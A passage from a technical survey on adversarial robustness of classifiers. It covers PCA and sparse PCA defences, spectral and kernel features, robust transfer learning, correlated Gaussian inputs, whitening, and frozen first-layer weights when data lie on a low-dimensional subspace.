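In principal component analysis (PCA), the rows of W are the orthonormal directions along which the data vary most. Any set of orthonormal rows gives ‖Wᵀv‖ = ‖v‖ and L = 1, so no subspace is more stable than another under ℓ2 attacks.

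In *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations*, Awasthi, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2019) studied the general problem of finding the r-dimensional subspace that loses as little of the data as possible, provided that no attack moves a projected point by more than κ times the attack's size. For ℓ2 attacks, κ is 1 for every subspace, so the condition has no effect and ordinary PCA solves the problem exactly and quickly.

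For ℓ∞ attacks, κ ranges from 1 to √d, and computing it for a given subspace is NP-hard. Awasthi and colleagues replace the problem with a convex one solvable in polynomial time. Suppose some r-dimensional subspace with constant κ loses a share s of the data's total squared length. For any γ between 0 and 1, their algorithm finds a subspace of at most r dimensions that loses at most (2 + γ)s, with a constant at most a fixed multiple of κ/√γ. The convex problem has d² unknowns, about a million for one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image. After a standard change of basis, they found 200-dimensional subspaces that kept more than 99% of each channel, with κ around 20. The maximum is 32, so even these subspaces let most of an ℓ∞ attack through.

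PCA can still help against ℓ2 attacks by discarding fragile directions. In the earlier example with the label 0.1a + 10b, the robust feature a varies far more than the fragile feature b. If the other coordinates also vary less than a, PCA with one component keeps a and drops b, and an ordinary readout then learns 0.1a instead of the fragile exact formula. However, PCA does not use the labels. If the label depended only on a third direction with standard deviation 1, PCA would still keep a and discard the only useful direction. When all directions have equal variance, as in most of the theory of multi-index models, PCA has no basis for choosing among them.

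Steunou and colleagues compared ordinary PCA with sparse PCA, which sets most entries of W to zero. They projected images onto 100 to 200 directions and trained a small nonlinear network on the projections, without adversarial training. On MNIST, sparse PCA kept about 5% of the weights in each direction. Under a one-step ℓ∞ attack of size 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse PCA but fell below 80% with ordinary PCA. At size 0.2, it was about 70% with sparse PCA and close to chance with ordinary PCA.

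Under ℓ2 attacks the difference was smaller. On MNIST, the two methods did about equally well against weak attacks, but sparse PCA lost accuracy more slowly as the attacks grew stronger. Sparse PCA's advantage was clearer on a second task, telling aeroplanes from frogs. However, the largest ℓ2 budget was only 0.2, while RobustBench uses 0.5 for colour images.

The paper's explanation is that sparsity shrinks the denominators in both certificates, but this holds only for ℓ∞. A direction with 100 entries of 0.1 and one with four entries of 0.5 both have length 1, so an ℓ2 attacker can change the input's projection onto either by the same amount. Their absolute entries add up to 10 and 2, so an ℓ∞ attacker can change the projection onto the sparse one only a fifth as much. Sparse directions also need not be orthogonal. If two rows of length 1 are at an angle of 60 degrees, a readout v that weights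 them equally has ‖Wᵀv‖ = 1.22‖v‖, which is worse than the ‖v‖ that PCA gives. Any advantage of sparse PCA under ℓ2 attacks must come from something else, such as larger margins or a smoother readout.

### Features from the distances between examples

Nonlinear features can do things that no projection can. Garg, Sharan and colleagues (2018), in *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features*, construct them from the distances between examples, without using labels. They connect every two examples that are at most T apart, then give each example i a number vᵢ so that connected examples have similar numbers. The numbers minimize

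Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)² over connected pairs, subject to Σ vᵢ = 0 and Σ vᵢ² = 1.

The two conditions rule out giving every example the same number, which would be perfectly robust but couldn't distinguish between examples. The solution is the second eigenvector of a matrix called the graph Laplacian, and the minimum is the matrix's second-smallest eigenvalue, λ₂. Later eigenvectors can be used as more features.

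Suppose T = 6ε and the examples form two clusters of equal size, with distances of at most 4ε within a cluster and at least 10ε between clusters. The feature has one value on the first cluster and the opposite value on the second. If an attacker moves every example by up to ε, each distance changes by at most 2ε. Examples in the same cluster therefore stay connected, examples in different clusters stay unconnected, and the feature does not change.

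For other datasets, Garg and colleagues prove that the list of feature values moves by at most

2√2 · √((λ₂⁺ − λ₂⁻) / (λ₃⁻ − λ₂⁻)),

apart from a possible flip of all the signs. The eigenvalues marked + belong to the graph with threshold T + 2ε, and those marked − to the graph with threshold T − 2ε. The bound is small when the data have one clear split that does not depend on the exact threshold. Two lists of length 1 are never more than √2 apart once the signs are matched, so the bound is informative only if the fraction is below 1/4.

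In one of their examples, the two classes lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 2 in many dimensions. Two random points are about 1.41 apart if both are on the inner sphere, 2.83 if both are on the outer sphere, and 2.24 if they are on different spheres. A distance threshold of about 1.66 therefore connects the inner points to one another and leaves the outer points isolated. The resulting features separate almost all of both spheres, even after attacks of length 1/8, and an ordinary linear readout can then classify the points. A nearest-neighbour classifier fails because outer points are closer to inner points than to one another. The label depends on the length of x, and hence on every direction, so there is no small set of hidden directions to find.

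A further theorem shows that if any function of the dataset is robust at budget ε, then the spectral feature is robust at ε/6, with a loss that depends on the graph. Finding a fragile spectral feature could therefore prove that no robust feature exists. But the theorem requires a graph with plenty of structure at distances as small as ε/3. Two standard Gaussian inputs in 100 dimensions are typically about 14 apart, so with ε = 1 no realistic dataset would have any connections at that distance. Gaussian inputs of this kind are also distributed the same way in every direction, so features computed without labels cannot single out the hidden directions.

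These features take a lot of computation. They require the distance between every pair of examples, about 60 million pairs for the 11,000 MNIST images that Garg and colleagues used, and then the eigenvectors of a matrix with one row and one column per image. To classify a new input, one adds it to the graph and computes the eigenvectors again. With 20 such features and a linear readout, their best version was more accurate than a small adversarially trained network against large attacks. However, they designed the attacks to fool that network, because computing gradients through the eigenvectors would have taken too much computation. As they acknowledge, attacks aimed at the spectral classifier might do more damage.

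They also tested whether the bound predicts how hard a dataset is to defend. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, they compared the bound with the error of an adversarially trained network under ℓ2 attacks of length 1. The correlation was 0.52 after they removed one outlier.

### Ordinary training on a robust network's features

Adversarial training is another source of stable features. In 2019, two groups tested how much of its robustness survives when ordinary training follows.

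In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues introduced the method that Li and Li later used to make robust and non-robust versions of datasets. They trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks of length 0.5. For each training image, they took an unrelated image, adjusted it until its last-layer features in the robust network matched those of the training image, and gave it the training image's label. Patterns that the robust network ignores come from the unrelated image, so they no longer predict the label. Finally, they trained a new network on the rebuilt images, without using attacks during training, and tested it on ordinary test images.

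| Training | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a standard network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, images rebuilt from a robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Standard training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data contain few fragile features. But the new network kept less than a third of the original's accuracy at ε = 0.5, partly because ordinary images differ from rebuilt ones. At ε = 0.25, its accuracy was 62% on new rebuilt images and 48% on ordinary ones. The method also still requires adversarial training, because it starts from an adversarially trained network.

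In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues changed each image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a random class, and relabelled it with that class. The new labels look wrong to a person, but a network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, so fragile features are useful enough to generalize on their own. Training an ordinary readout for accuracy therefore favors using these features when they are available.

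Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, tested the separation more directly. They took adversarially trained networks, reset the last few of their 17 blocks and retrained only those blocks on unchanged images. Accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of 8/255 rose slightly when they retrained only the final layers, but fell suddenly once they retrained more blocks.

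The losses were larger when the features were moved to a new task. They froze a robust network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and fitted a new last layer to CIFAR-10. It reached 72.05% ordinary accuracy and 17.70% under attack. With features from a standard network, the figures were 83.05% and 0.00%. The network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 itself kept 45.84% under the same attack. When training examples for the new task were scarce, though, freezing robust features from a larger dataset gave the best average of ordinary and robust accuracy among the methods they compared.

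Carletti, Terzi and Susto (2022), in *On the Properties of Adversarially-Trained CNNs*, found that a new readout does not always preserve robustness, even on the original task. They trained networks against ℓ2 attacks of several sizes, then retrained only the last layer on unchanged images. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for networks tested against attacks of the same size as those used in training.

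| ε | No attack, original readout | No attack, new readout | Under attack, original readout | Under attack, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.34% | 88.78% | 68.30% | 67.16% |
| 1 | 80.14% | 82.53% | 51.44% | 46.77% |
| 2 | 64.43% | 72.23% | 33.38% | 20.36% |
| 3 | 59.25% | 67.69% | 22.85% | 8.71% |
| 4 | 46.54% | 56.48% | 16.26% | 4.87% |

At ε = 0.5, the new readout makes little difference, much as Shafahi and colleagues found for ℓ∞ attacks. At ε = 2, it raises ordinary accuracy by about 8 percentage points and lowers accuracy under attack by 13. The frozen layers must therefore contain fragile but predictive combinations of features that the new readout uses and the original did not. In the example with the label 0.1a + 10b, a network could compute both a and b but give b no weight in its readout. An ordinary readout trained on the same two features would give b a weight of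 10.

Carletti and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may leave fragile features in place because the network learns them early, when attacks are still weak. This fits Li and Li's analysis, in which adversarial training begins by learning non-robust features. In Huang and colleagues' 2026 tests, diffusion-model features also fell short with ordinary readouts and needed robust training to be competitive.

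### Attacks on the features themselves

Another approach starts from features with a known Lipschitz constant and trains the readout against attacks on the features. Kernel methods suit this approach well. A kernel k(x, x′) measures how similar two inputs are and equals the dot product of their feature vectors φ(x) and φ(x′), which may have infinitely many entries. The predictor is linear in these features, f(x) = ⟨f, φ(x)⟩, and ‖f‖ is the length of its weight vector.

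Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025), in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, let the attacker add any vector of length up to ρ to φ(x). Because the predictor is linear in the features, the worst loss is exactly

(|f(x) − y| + ρ‖f‖)².

The formula replaces the search for the worst attack, and the training problem is convex. Their algorithm solves it by repeatedly fitting an ordinary penalized kernel regression, with new weights on the examples each time. A few fits are usually enough, and each takes about n³ operations for n examples.

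A guarantee for the features also covers attacks on the input, provided that those attacks move the features by at most ρ. For the Gaussian kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), the definition of the feature vectors gives

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖² = 2 − 2·exp(−γ‖δ‖²).

The guarantee therefore covers every input attack with

‖δ‖ ≤ √((1/γ)·log(2/(2 − ρ²))).

The published formula has ρ where ρ² should be, because its derivation drops a square. This matters for small budgets. With γ = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the corrected formula guarantees robustness to input attacks up to length 0.07, while the published formula gives 0.23.

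Every input attack within the limit corresponds to an allowed attack on the features, so a low loss under feature attacks guarantees a low loss under those input attacks. A high loss under feature attacks does not show that the predictor is vulnerable, because most feature attacks correspond to no input. Lowering γ extends the guarantee to larger input attacks, but the features then change more slowly with the input, so f needs larger weights to fit a function that varies quickly.

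Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on Abalone, a standard regression dataset. The table shows R², the share of the label's variance that the predictor explains.

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 attack of 0.01 | ℓ2 attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression, no attacks | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| ℓ2 attacks on the input | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Attacks on the features, ρ = 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
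| Attacks on the features, ρ = 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

The smaller feature budget gave much better protection against the stronger attack, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. It also beat direct training against input attacks. Ribeiro and colleagues suspect this is because their problem is easier to optimize. The paper gives two values for the direct method's training budget, 0.05 and 0.1, and if the lower one was used, that would explain part of the gap.

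A kernel fixes its features in advance, so this method does not learn hidden directions. One of its error bounds for ordinary prediction is proportional to R/√n, where R is the length of the weight vector that represents the true function. The input dimension d does not appear in this bound, but R can grow with d. The Gaussian kernel's features are fixed and rotationally symmetric, so Lee and colleagues' figure of d^q samples for learning a polynomial of degree q applies here too.

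## What if the hidden directions are correlated with the rest of the input?

The guarantees for the two-stage defence require the independence assumption, which many real inputs violate. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness, so a feature computed from a few pixels is correlated with the pixels around them. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues show that the hidden directions may then no longer be the best ones for robust prediction. Their example uses Gaussian inputs and linear predictors, for which the best weights have an exact formula.

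### The best linear weights

Suppose the input x has mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which lists the covariance of every pair of coordinates. The label is u·x plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ², and u has length 1. On unchanged inputs, the error of the predictor w·x is then Gaussian with variance

s² = (w − u)ᵀΣ(w − u) + σ².

The worst attack adds ε‖w‖ to the size of the error, which averages √(2/π)·s, or about 0.80s, without an attack. Squaring the sum and averaging gives

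AR(w) = s² + 2√(2/π)·ε·s·‖w‖ + ε²‖w‖².

At a minimum where s and ‖w‖ are both above zero, the derivative vanishes. This condition simplifies to Σ(w − u) + λw = 0, or

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Σu, with λ = (ε² + √(2/π)·ε·s/‖w‖) / (1 + √(2/π)·ε·‖w‖/s).

Ridge regression with penalty λ and unlimited data would give the same weights. Because λ depends on w, we have to solve the two equations together.

The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the input's components are uncorrelated. If the input has variance v along an eigenvector, the formula multiplies u's component in that direction by v/(v + λ). As Dohmatob and Scetbon note for attacks in any norm, the best weights are a compromise between u, which minimizes the ordinary error, and zero, which gives an attacker nothing to exploit. The path from u to zero is straight if the variances are equal, but otherwise it bends because the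 low-variance components shrink first.

For λ > 0, w therefore points along u only if u is an eigenvector of Σ. For Gaussian inputs, u is an eigenvector exactly when u·x is independent of every coordinate orthogonal to u.

### An example with two coordinates

Let x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and let the label be x₁ without noise, so that u = (1, 0).

| Attack budget ε | λ | Best weights | Angle to u | AR at best weights | AR at best multiple of u |
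|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | (1, 0) | 0° | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | (0.82, 0.13) | 9° | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| 0.906 | 0.5 | (0.53, 0.25) | 25° | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 1.8 | (0.30, 0.20) | 34° | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The second coordinate is useful because it is correlated with the first. A predictor can shorten w by moving some of its weight from x₁ to x₂, and still follow the label fairly well. For example, weights of 0.5 on each coordinate have length 0.71, compared with 1 for a weight of 1 on a single coordinate. At ε = 0.906, the best weights have length 0.59, compared with 0.74 for the best multiple of u. Their ordinary squared error is higher, 0.094 instead of 0.068, but the attacker can do much less damage.

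The proof of the theorem about hidden directions replaces a predictor with its average over the other coordinates. Here that average is 0.73x₁, which has an adversarial risk of 0.80, compared with 0.64 for the original predictor. The average is computed as if x₂ always moved with x₁, but an attacker can move x₁ alone.

A nonlinear readout on x₁ can't close this gap. If two inputs have values of x₁ that differ by 2ε, an attacker can move both to the midpoint. A predictor that uses only x₁ must then give them the same output, so the sizes of their worst errors add up to at least 2ε. Applying this argument across the whole range of x₁ gives a lower bound of 0.74 on the adversarial risk of any function of x₁ alone at ε = 0.906. The two-stage defence could not get below 0.74 even if it recovered u perfectly, while adversarially training the first layer as well could reach 0.64.

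Stopping standard training early makes the model more robust here. Gradient descent from zero first moves along the average of y·x, which is Σu = (1, 0.8), and only later turns towards u. With unlimited data and small steps, stopping at the best time gives an adversarial risk of 0.65, close to the optimum.

The gap can be wider in higher dimensions. Suppose 100 coordinates each have variance 1, every pair has correlation 0.5, the label is again x₁, and ε = 1. The best multiple of u has an adversarial risk of 0.90. The best linear predictor puts a weight of about 0.14 on x₁ and 0.008 on each of the other 99 coordinates, which lowers the risk to 0.56. In the earlier example with independent coordinates, small extra weights like these made the predictor less robust.

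In these examples, the correlation between x₁ and the other coordinates makes a lower robust risk possible. If x₁ were independent of them, no linear predictor could have a robust risk below 0.80 at ε = 0.906 or below 0.90 at ε = 1. A defence that keeps only the hidden direction loses this benefit.

### How large the attack has to be

The published version of the example needs two corrections. The formula for the adversarial risk in the appendix by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues omits the factor ε from the middle term, so at ε = 0 it doesn't reduce to the standard risk. The appendix also considers labels without noise and gives a formula in which λ is positive for every budget, which would mean that even the smallest attack changes the best direction. In fact, the best weights stay exactly at u until ε exceeds

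√(2/π) / ‖Σ^(−1/2)u‖,

as Xing and colleagues proved. The reason is the same as with independent coordinates.

For Gaussian inputs, 1/‖Σ^(−1/2)u‖ is the standard deviation of the part of u·x that the coordinates orthogonal to u can't predict. In the two-coordinate example, x₂ predicts x₁ with an error of standard deviation 0.6, so the threshold is 0.80 × 0.6 = 0.48. It would be 0.80 if the coordinates were independent and 0.11 if their correlation were 0.99. The better the other coordinates predict the hidden one, the smaller the attack at which they become worth using.

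In the example, however, correlation raises the budget at which the best linear predictor starts to output zero. This budget is ‖Σu‖ / (√(2/π)·‖Σ^(1/2)u‖), which is 1.61 in the example, compared with 1.25 for independent coordinates.

Label noise removes the lower threshold, as it does for independent coordinates, so the direction shifts as soon as ε is above zero. For small budgets, λ is about 0.80·σ·ε. With noise of variance 1 and ε = 0.1, the best weights in the two-coordinate example are about (0.80, 0.14), which is 10 degrees from u. The benefit is small at this budget, with an adversarial risk of 1.15 compared with 1.16 for the best multiple of u.

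### Which directions to add

The theorem still applies to Gaussian inputs if we enlarge the hidden subspace, an extension we derive here. The enlarged subspace is the smallest one that contains all the hidden directions and that Σ maps into itself. The input's coordinates inside this subspace are uncorrelated with those outside it, and uncorrelated Gaussian coordinates are independent. If the label is g(Ux) plus independent noise, it depends on the input only through the coordinates inside. The independence assumption therefore holds for the enlarged subspace, and no predictor, linear or not, gains robustness to ℓ2 attacks by using coordinates outside it.

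The size of the enlarged subspace depends on where the correlations come from. If each coordinate is a weighted sum of r shared random factors plus its own independent noise, with the same noise variance for every coordinate, the subspace has at most k + r dimensions. The example with 100 coordinates has one shared factor, so two directions are enough, u and the average of all the coordinates. Principal component analysis can find the directions of the shared factors from unlabelled inputs. A modified two-stage defence could therefore add the first r principal components to the learned features before training the readout adversarially.

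But if the input has a different variance along each of the d eigenvectors and u has a component along all of them, the enlarged subspace is the whole input space. The exact theorem then gives no reduction in dimension, although a few directions may still be nearly enough.

Learning the covariance also takes data. Xing and colleagues' two-stage estimator uses estimates of both Σ and u. They also prove a lower bound for any method that learns the robust weights from n examples. Even without label noise, the mean squared error of the estimated weights is at least of order d/n in the worst case over a range of covariance matrices and budgets. By contrast, ordinary regression recovers u exactly from d examples when there are no attacks or noise.

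So when the covariance is unknown, the additional data needed for robustness can grow with d. This weakens the claim by Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues that robustness requires no dimension-dependent extra data, but their theorem still holds because it assumes independence. The additional data also grows no faster with d than the data needed to estimate u from noisy labels, and much of it can be unlabelled because estimating Σ requires only inputs.

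### How adversarial training reaches these weights

Sabelli shows how adversarial training finds the ridge solution. The analysis covers stochastic gradient descent that uses each example once and computes the worst attack exactly at every step. The input can have any covariance matrix with bounded variances. Individual runs are random, but in high dimensions their adversarial risk closely follows a curve given by a system of differential equations. As the dimension d grows, the deviation from this curve shrinks almost as fast as 1/√d.

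For a linear predictor with squared error, the average adversarial step is equivalent to an ordinary step with a different learning rate and a ridge penalty. Both changes depend on one number, q = ‖w‖/s, the length of the weights divided by the root-mean-square error on unattacked inputs. The learning rate is multiplied by 1 + 0.80·ε·q, and the penalty is

λ = (ε² + 0.80·ε/q) / (1 + 0.80·ε·q).

This is the same formula as for the best weights, but evaluated at the current ones. Early in training the weights are short and the error is large, so q is small and the penalty is strong. The strong penalty is another form of the effect seen earlier with a single neuron, where attacks held back features the network had only begun to learn. As the fit improves, q rises, the penalty weakens and the effective learning rate increases.

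If q settles at a fixed value, the weights settle around the ridge solution for the corresponding λ. Sabelli derives a fixed-point equation for that value. When the learning rate is close to zero and the labels have no noise, it reduces to

q = ‖w(λ)‖ / s(λ),

where w(λ) is the ridge solution, s(λ) is its error, and λ depends on q through the formula above. In the two-coordinate example with ε = 0.906, the solution is q ≈ 1.93 and λ = 0.5, and the weights are those in the table. At larger learning rates the equation has extra terms for the randomness of individual steps, and the risk settles above its minimum.

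The equation provably has only one admissible solution for budgets up to about 109 times the input's smallest nonzero standard deviation. The result relies on the assumption that q converges, which Sabelli supports with simulations but doesn't prove.

Adversarial training also needs a learning rate that falls over time. In ordinary least squares without label noise, every example has zero error at the optimum, so the random part of each step disappears there. Any constant learning rate below a fixed limit then brings the weights closer to the optimum at every step, on average. Under attack, each example still has an error at the optimum. The gradients cancel on average, but a step based on one example moves the weights away. The largest learning rate that still reduces the expected distance to the optimum falls to zero as the weights approach it, so no constant rate guarantees progress at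 every step. Noisy labels cause the same problem without an attack.

Unequal variances make the learning rate even harder to choose. Sabelli compares two idealized rules that require information unavailable in real training. Exact line search picks the rate that lowers the adversarial risk most in the next step, and the Polyak rule picks the rate that brings the weights closest to the optimum. When most of the remaining error lies along low-variance directions, line search can take much smaller steps than the Polyak rule. The ridge penalty reduces this difference, so the difference matters less for stronger attacks.

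### Which covariance structures help or hurt

The same problem can arise when the input coordinates are independent but have different variances. Rotating the axes of the two-coordinate example by 45 degrees gives independent coordinates with variances of 1.8 and 0.2, and a hidden direction that weights them equally. Rotation doesn't change the Euclidean length of an attack, so all the risks stay the same.

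In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) study this kind of input for classification. They divide the coordinates into blocks with different variances and derive exact formulas for the error of an adversarially trained linear classifier as the numbers of dimensions and examples grow in proportion. They also separate the error under attack into ordinary mistakes and correct predictions that an attack can flip. Simulations with d = 1,000 agreed well with the formulas.

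If all the coordinates have the same variance, adversarial training brings no benefit once data are plentiful. The difference in error between training with and without attacks shrinks in proportion to d/n. The ridge formula suggests that this happens because training with attacks changes only the length of the weights, and a linear classifier's decisions depend only on their direction.

Tanner and colleagues consider two blocks and vary how strongly training protects each. The block with the larger variance is more robust. Protecting the low-variance block more strongly causes more ordinary mistakes but leaves fewer predictions that an attack can flip. The total error falls if the attacks are small enough. Protecting both blocks equally, as ordinary ℓ2 adversarial training does, already works well, because equal perturbations affect the low-variance block more. In experiments on CIFAR-10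 and FashionMNIST (small images of clothing), equal protection and protection in inverse proportion to the variance were both effective.

In natural images, the variances along successive eigenvectors fall roughly as a power law. A steeper fall leaves more fragile directions. In simulations with power-law variances, adversarial training reduced the number of predictions an attack could flip but caused more ordinary mistakes, and the combined total didn't always fall.

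Tanner and colleagues consider attacks that can perturb the input further in some directions than in others. If the attacker's strongest directions are orthogonal to u, strong enough adversarial training can remove the effect of the attack almost completely, since the classifier can ignore those directions without losing accuracy. If the strongest direction is u itself, making the classifier more robust lowers its accuracy, and one has to tune the strength of adversarial training to balance the two.

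All these formulas assume Gaussian inputs. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) cites work suggesting that such simple models often describe real datasets well in high dimensions, where many details of the input distribution average out. That work concerns generalized linear models, so it may not carry over to networks that learn their features.

### Does whitening the inputs help?

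Whitening is a standard way to remove correlations. It replaces x with z = Σ^(−1/2)x, whose coordinates all have variance 1. The label u·x becomes (Σ^(1/2)u)·z, so it still depends on a single hidden direction. For Gaussian inputs, the independence assumption now holds.

However, whitening also turns the ball of allowed attacks into an ellipsoid, because an attack δ on x becomes Σ^(−1/2)δ on z. Along an eigenvector of Σ with variance v, the attacker can move z by up to ε/√v. In the two-coordinate example with ε = 0.906, the limits are 0.68 along the high-variance direction and 2.03 along the low-variance direction. As with an ℓ∞ limit, projecting an attack onto the hidden subspace can take it outside the allowed set, so the theorem about hidden directions no longer applies.

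Whitening therefore satisfies one condition of the theorem but violates another. It also doesn't change which linear predictions are possible, because every linear predictor of z is also a linear predictor of x. The best linear predictor still has an adversarial risk of 0.64, and the best one that uses only the hidden direction has a risk of 0.80.

One could train against a ball in the whitened space instead of the ellipsoid. The best linear weights would then always be a multiple of u in the original coordinates, so their risk under the real attack would be at least 0.80. A ball containing the whole ellipsoid would need a radius of 2.03. This is above the limit of 1.25 for independent coordinates, so the best linear predictor would output zero for every input.

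Whitening does work if the attacker's limit is itself proportional to the input's standard deviation in each direction. Suppose the allowed attacks form an ellipsoid with matrix Σ_v, as in the model of Tanner and colleagues. The attacker can then move a linear prediction by ε√(wᵀΣ_v w), and the best weights become

w = (Σ + λΣ_v)⁻¹Σu.

If Σ_v equals Σ, these weights are u/(1 + λ), so they always point along u. Whitening turns this ellipsoid into a ball, so the theorem applies in full. But an attacker with a Euclidean budget isn't restricted to the ellipsoid, and can move the input as far along a low-variance direction as along a high-variance one.

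For Euclidean attacks, doing the opposite can help. *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (2017) proposes "anti-whitening", which exaggerates the differences in variance between the principal components, and reports that it can make classifiers more robust. Ridge regression suggests why this may be. If the transformation multiplies each component by its standard deviation, ridge regression with penalty μ on the transformed inputs multiplies u's component along an eigenvector by v²/(v² + μ) instead of v/(v + μ), so it suppresses low-variance directions more strongly. After whitening, the factor is 1/(1 + μ) in every direction, so the penalty doesn't suppress fragile directions more than others. With the best penalty for each method at ε = 0.906, the adversarial risk in the two-coordinate example is 0.80 after whitening, 0.68 after this form of anti-whitening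 and 0.64 with no transformation.

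## What if the data lie on or near a low-dimensional subspace?

In a multi-index model, the label depends on only a few directions, but the inputs can vary in all d directions. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues assume such a model and distinguish it from the assumption that the inputs themselves vary in only a few directions, which they do not make. If x has 100 independent Gaussian coordinates and the label is x₁, the label depends on one direction while the data vary in all 100. If instead the last 90 coordinates are always zero and the label depends on each of the first ten, the data vary in only ten directions and the label depends on all of them.

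When both claims are true, the theorem about hidden directions can still hold. A coordinate that is always zero is independent of everything else, so it satisfies the independence assumption. A robust predictor does not need that coordinate, but standard training may still leave nonzero weight on it.

### Weights that training never changes

Suppose that the label is x₁, a standard Gaussian, and that x₂ is always zero. A linear predictor with weights (1, 0.98) then predicts every label exactly. At ε = 1 its adversarial risk is 1.96, compared with 1 for the weights (1, 0). In the earlier examples, the unnecessary weights slightly reduced accuracy, so standard training on enough data would have shrunk them. Here, the weight on x₂ doesn't affect predictions on unperturbed inputs, and gradient descent leaves it at its starting value because each update is proportional to x₂, which is always zero.

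Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, show that the same thing happens in a network

N(x) = Σ uᵢσ(wᵢ·x)

with m ReLU neurons. The entries of each wᵢ start as random Gaussian numbers with variance 1/d, a standard choice. The readout weights uᵢ stay fixed at ±1/√m, with random signs. The labels are +1 and −1, and the inputs lie on a subspace P of dimension d − ℓ, so ℓ is the number of directions in which the data don't vary. Gradient descent trains only the first layer, using the logistic loss.

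For any single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a scalar multiple of x. Since x lies in P, so does every update. The part of wᵢ orthogonal to P therefore never changes, and its length is about √(ℓ/d), which is close to 1 when the dimension of P is much smaller than d.

Now take an input x₀ in P, and let k be the number of active neurons, those with wᵢ·x₀ ≥ 0 (k does not count hidden directions here). Melamed and colleagues prove that the gradient of the output with respect to the input, restricted to the directions orthogonal to P, has length at least

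√(kℓ/(2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). The proof adds up the frozen parts of the active neurons. These are still independent random vectors, because training never touched them, so they don't cancel completely.

CIFAR-10 images have d = 3,072, and 98 directions account for 90% of their variance. If the images lay exactly in the subspace spanned by those directions, ℓ would be 3,072 − 98 = 2,974. With half the neurons active, the bound is 0.49 and the typical length is 0.70. To a first approximation, an attacker with ε = 1 could move the output by 0.70 without changing the image along any of the 98 directions.

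A large gradient doesn't guarantee a successful attack, since neurons can switch on or off along the way. A second theorem therefore constructs one. The attack combines the frozen parts of all the neurons, with signs that raise the inputs of the neurons pushing towards the wrong label. Let k′ be the number of active neurons whose readout weight has the opposite sign to N(x₀). The attack flips the sign of the output and has length at most

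8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ),

with probability at least 1 − 5(me^(−ℓ/16) + d^(−1/2)). Apart from its sign, the direction is the same for every input in P.

If the ratios k′/m and ℓ/d stay fixed, the bound grows only with the output, whereas the length of the input grows like √d. But the constants are large. In the CIFAR-10 example, with k′/m = 1/4 and an output of 1, the bound is 46, while an input with coordinates of size 1 has length 55. Dividing the output by the typical gradient gives an estimate of about 1.4, which is probably more realistic for a wide network. The theorem also requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows at most 8 neurons in this example. Melamed and colleagues describe this condition as a limitation of their proof, and the gradient bound doesn't need it.

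### Does this break the two-stage defence?

Deleting the frozen part of every first-layer neuron makes attacks orthogonal to P useless without changing the predictions on P. Standard training doesn't remove the frozen parts because they don't affect the training loss.

Adversarial training of the first layer avoids the problem, because attacked inputs leave P and so produce gradients in the unused directions. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024) argue in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* that the attacked inputs fill a region with the full dimension of the input space, so no direction is left unused. They add that adversarial training may need so much data because these inputs fill so many dimensions.

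The two-stage defence trains its first layer without attacks, but it doesn't have to keep the frozen weights. In the one-step recovery procedure for several hidden directions, weight decay exactly cancels the starting weights and the gradient replaces them. That gradient lies in P, so the new weights have no component outside P.

Even if some random weights remained, the limit on the readout would reduce their effect. Melamed and colleagues' readout weights have total length 1 at any width, whereas the two-stage defence limits this length to r_a/√m for m neurons. If the remaining weights are random and unrelated, then by a rough calculation an attack orthogonal to P can move the output by at most about r_a·ε·(1/√m + 1/√d). With m = d = 10,000, that is 2% of the general limit of r_a·ε. The frozen weights are therefore a bigger problem for ordinary networks than for wide networks with a restricted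 readout.

### Smaller starting weights and regularization

Melamed and colleagues propose two remedies that don't require training on attacks. The first is to start training with smaller weights. If each starting weight has standard deviation β, the gradient orthogonal to P is at most β√(2kℓ/m) with high probability. Choosing β = 1/(d√2) reduces this to at most 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR-10. A successful attack on an output of constant size must then be roughly as long as the input. For CIFAR-10, these starting weights are 78 times smaller than standard.

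The other remedy is ℓ2 regularization, which adds (λ/2)·‖w‖² to the loss. With step size η, each training step multiplies the otherwise frozen weights by 1 − ηλ. This decay can be slow. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.005, the values from one of the paper's small experiments, shrinking these weights 78-fold takes about 44,000 steps.

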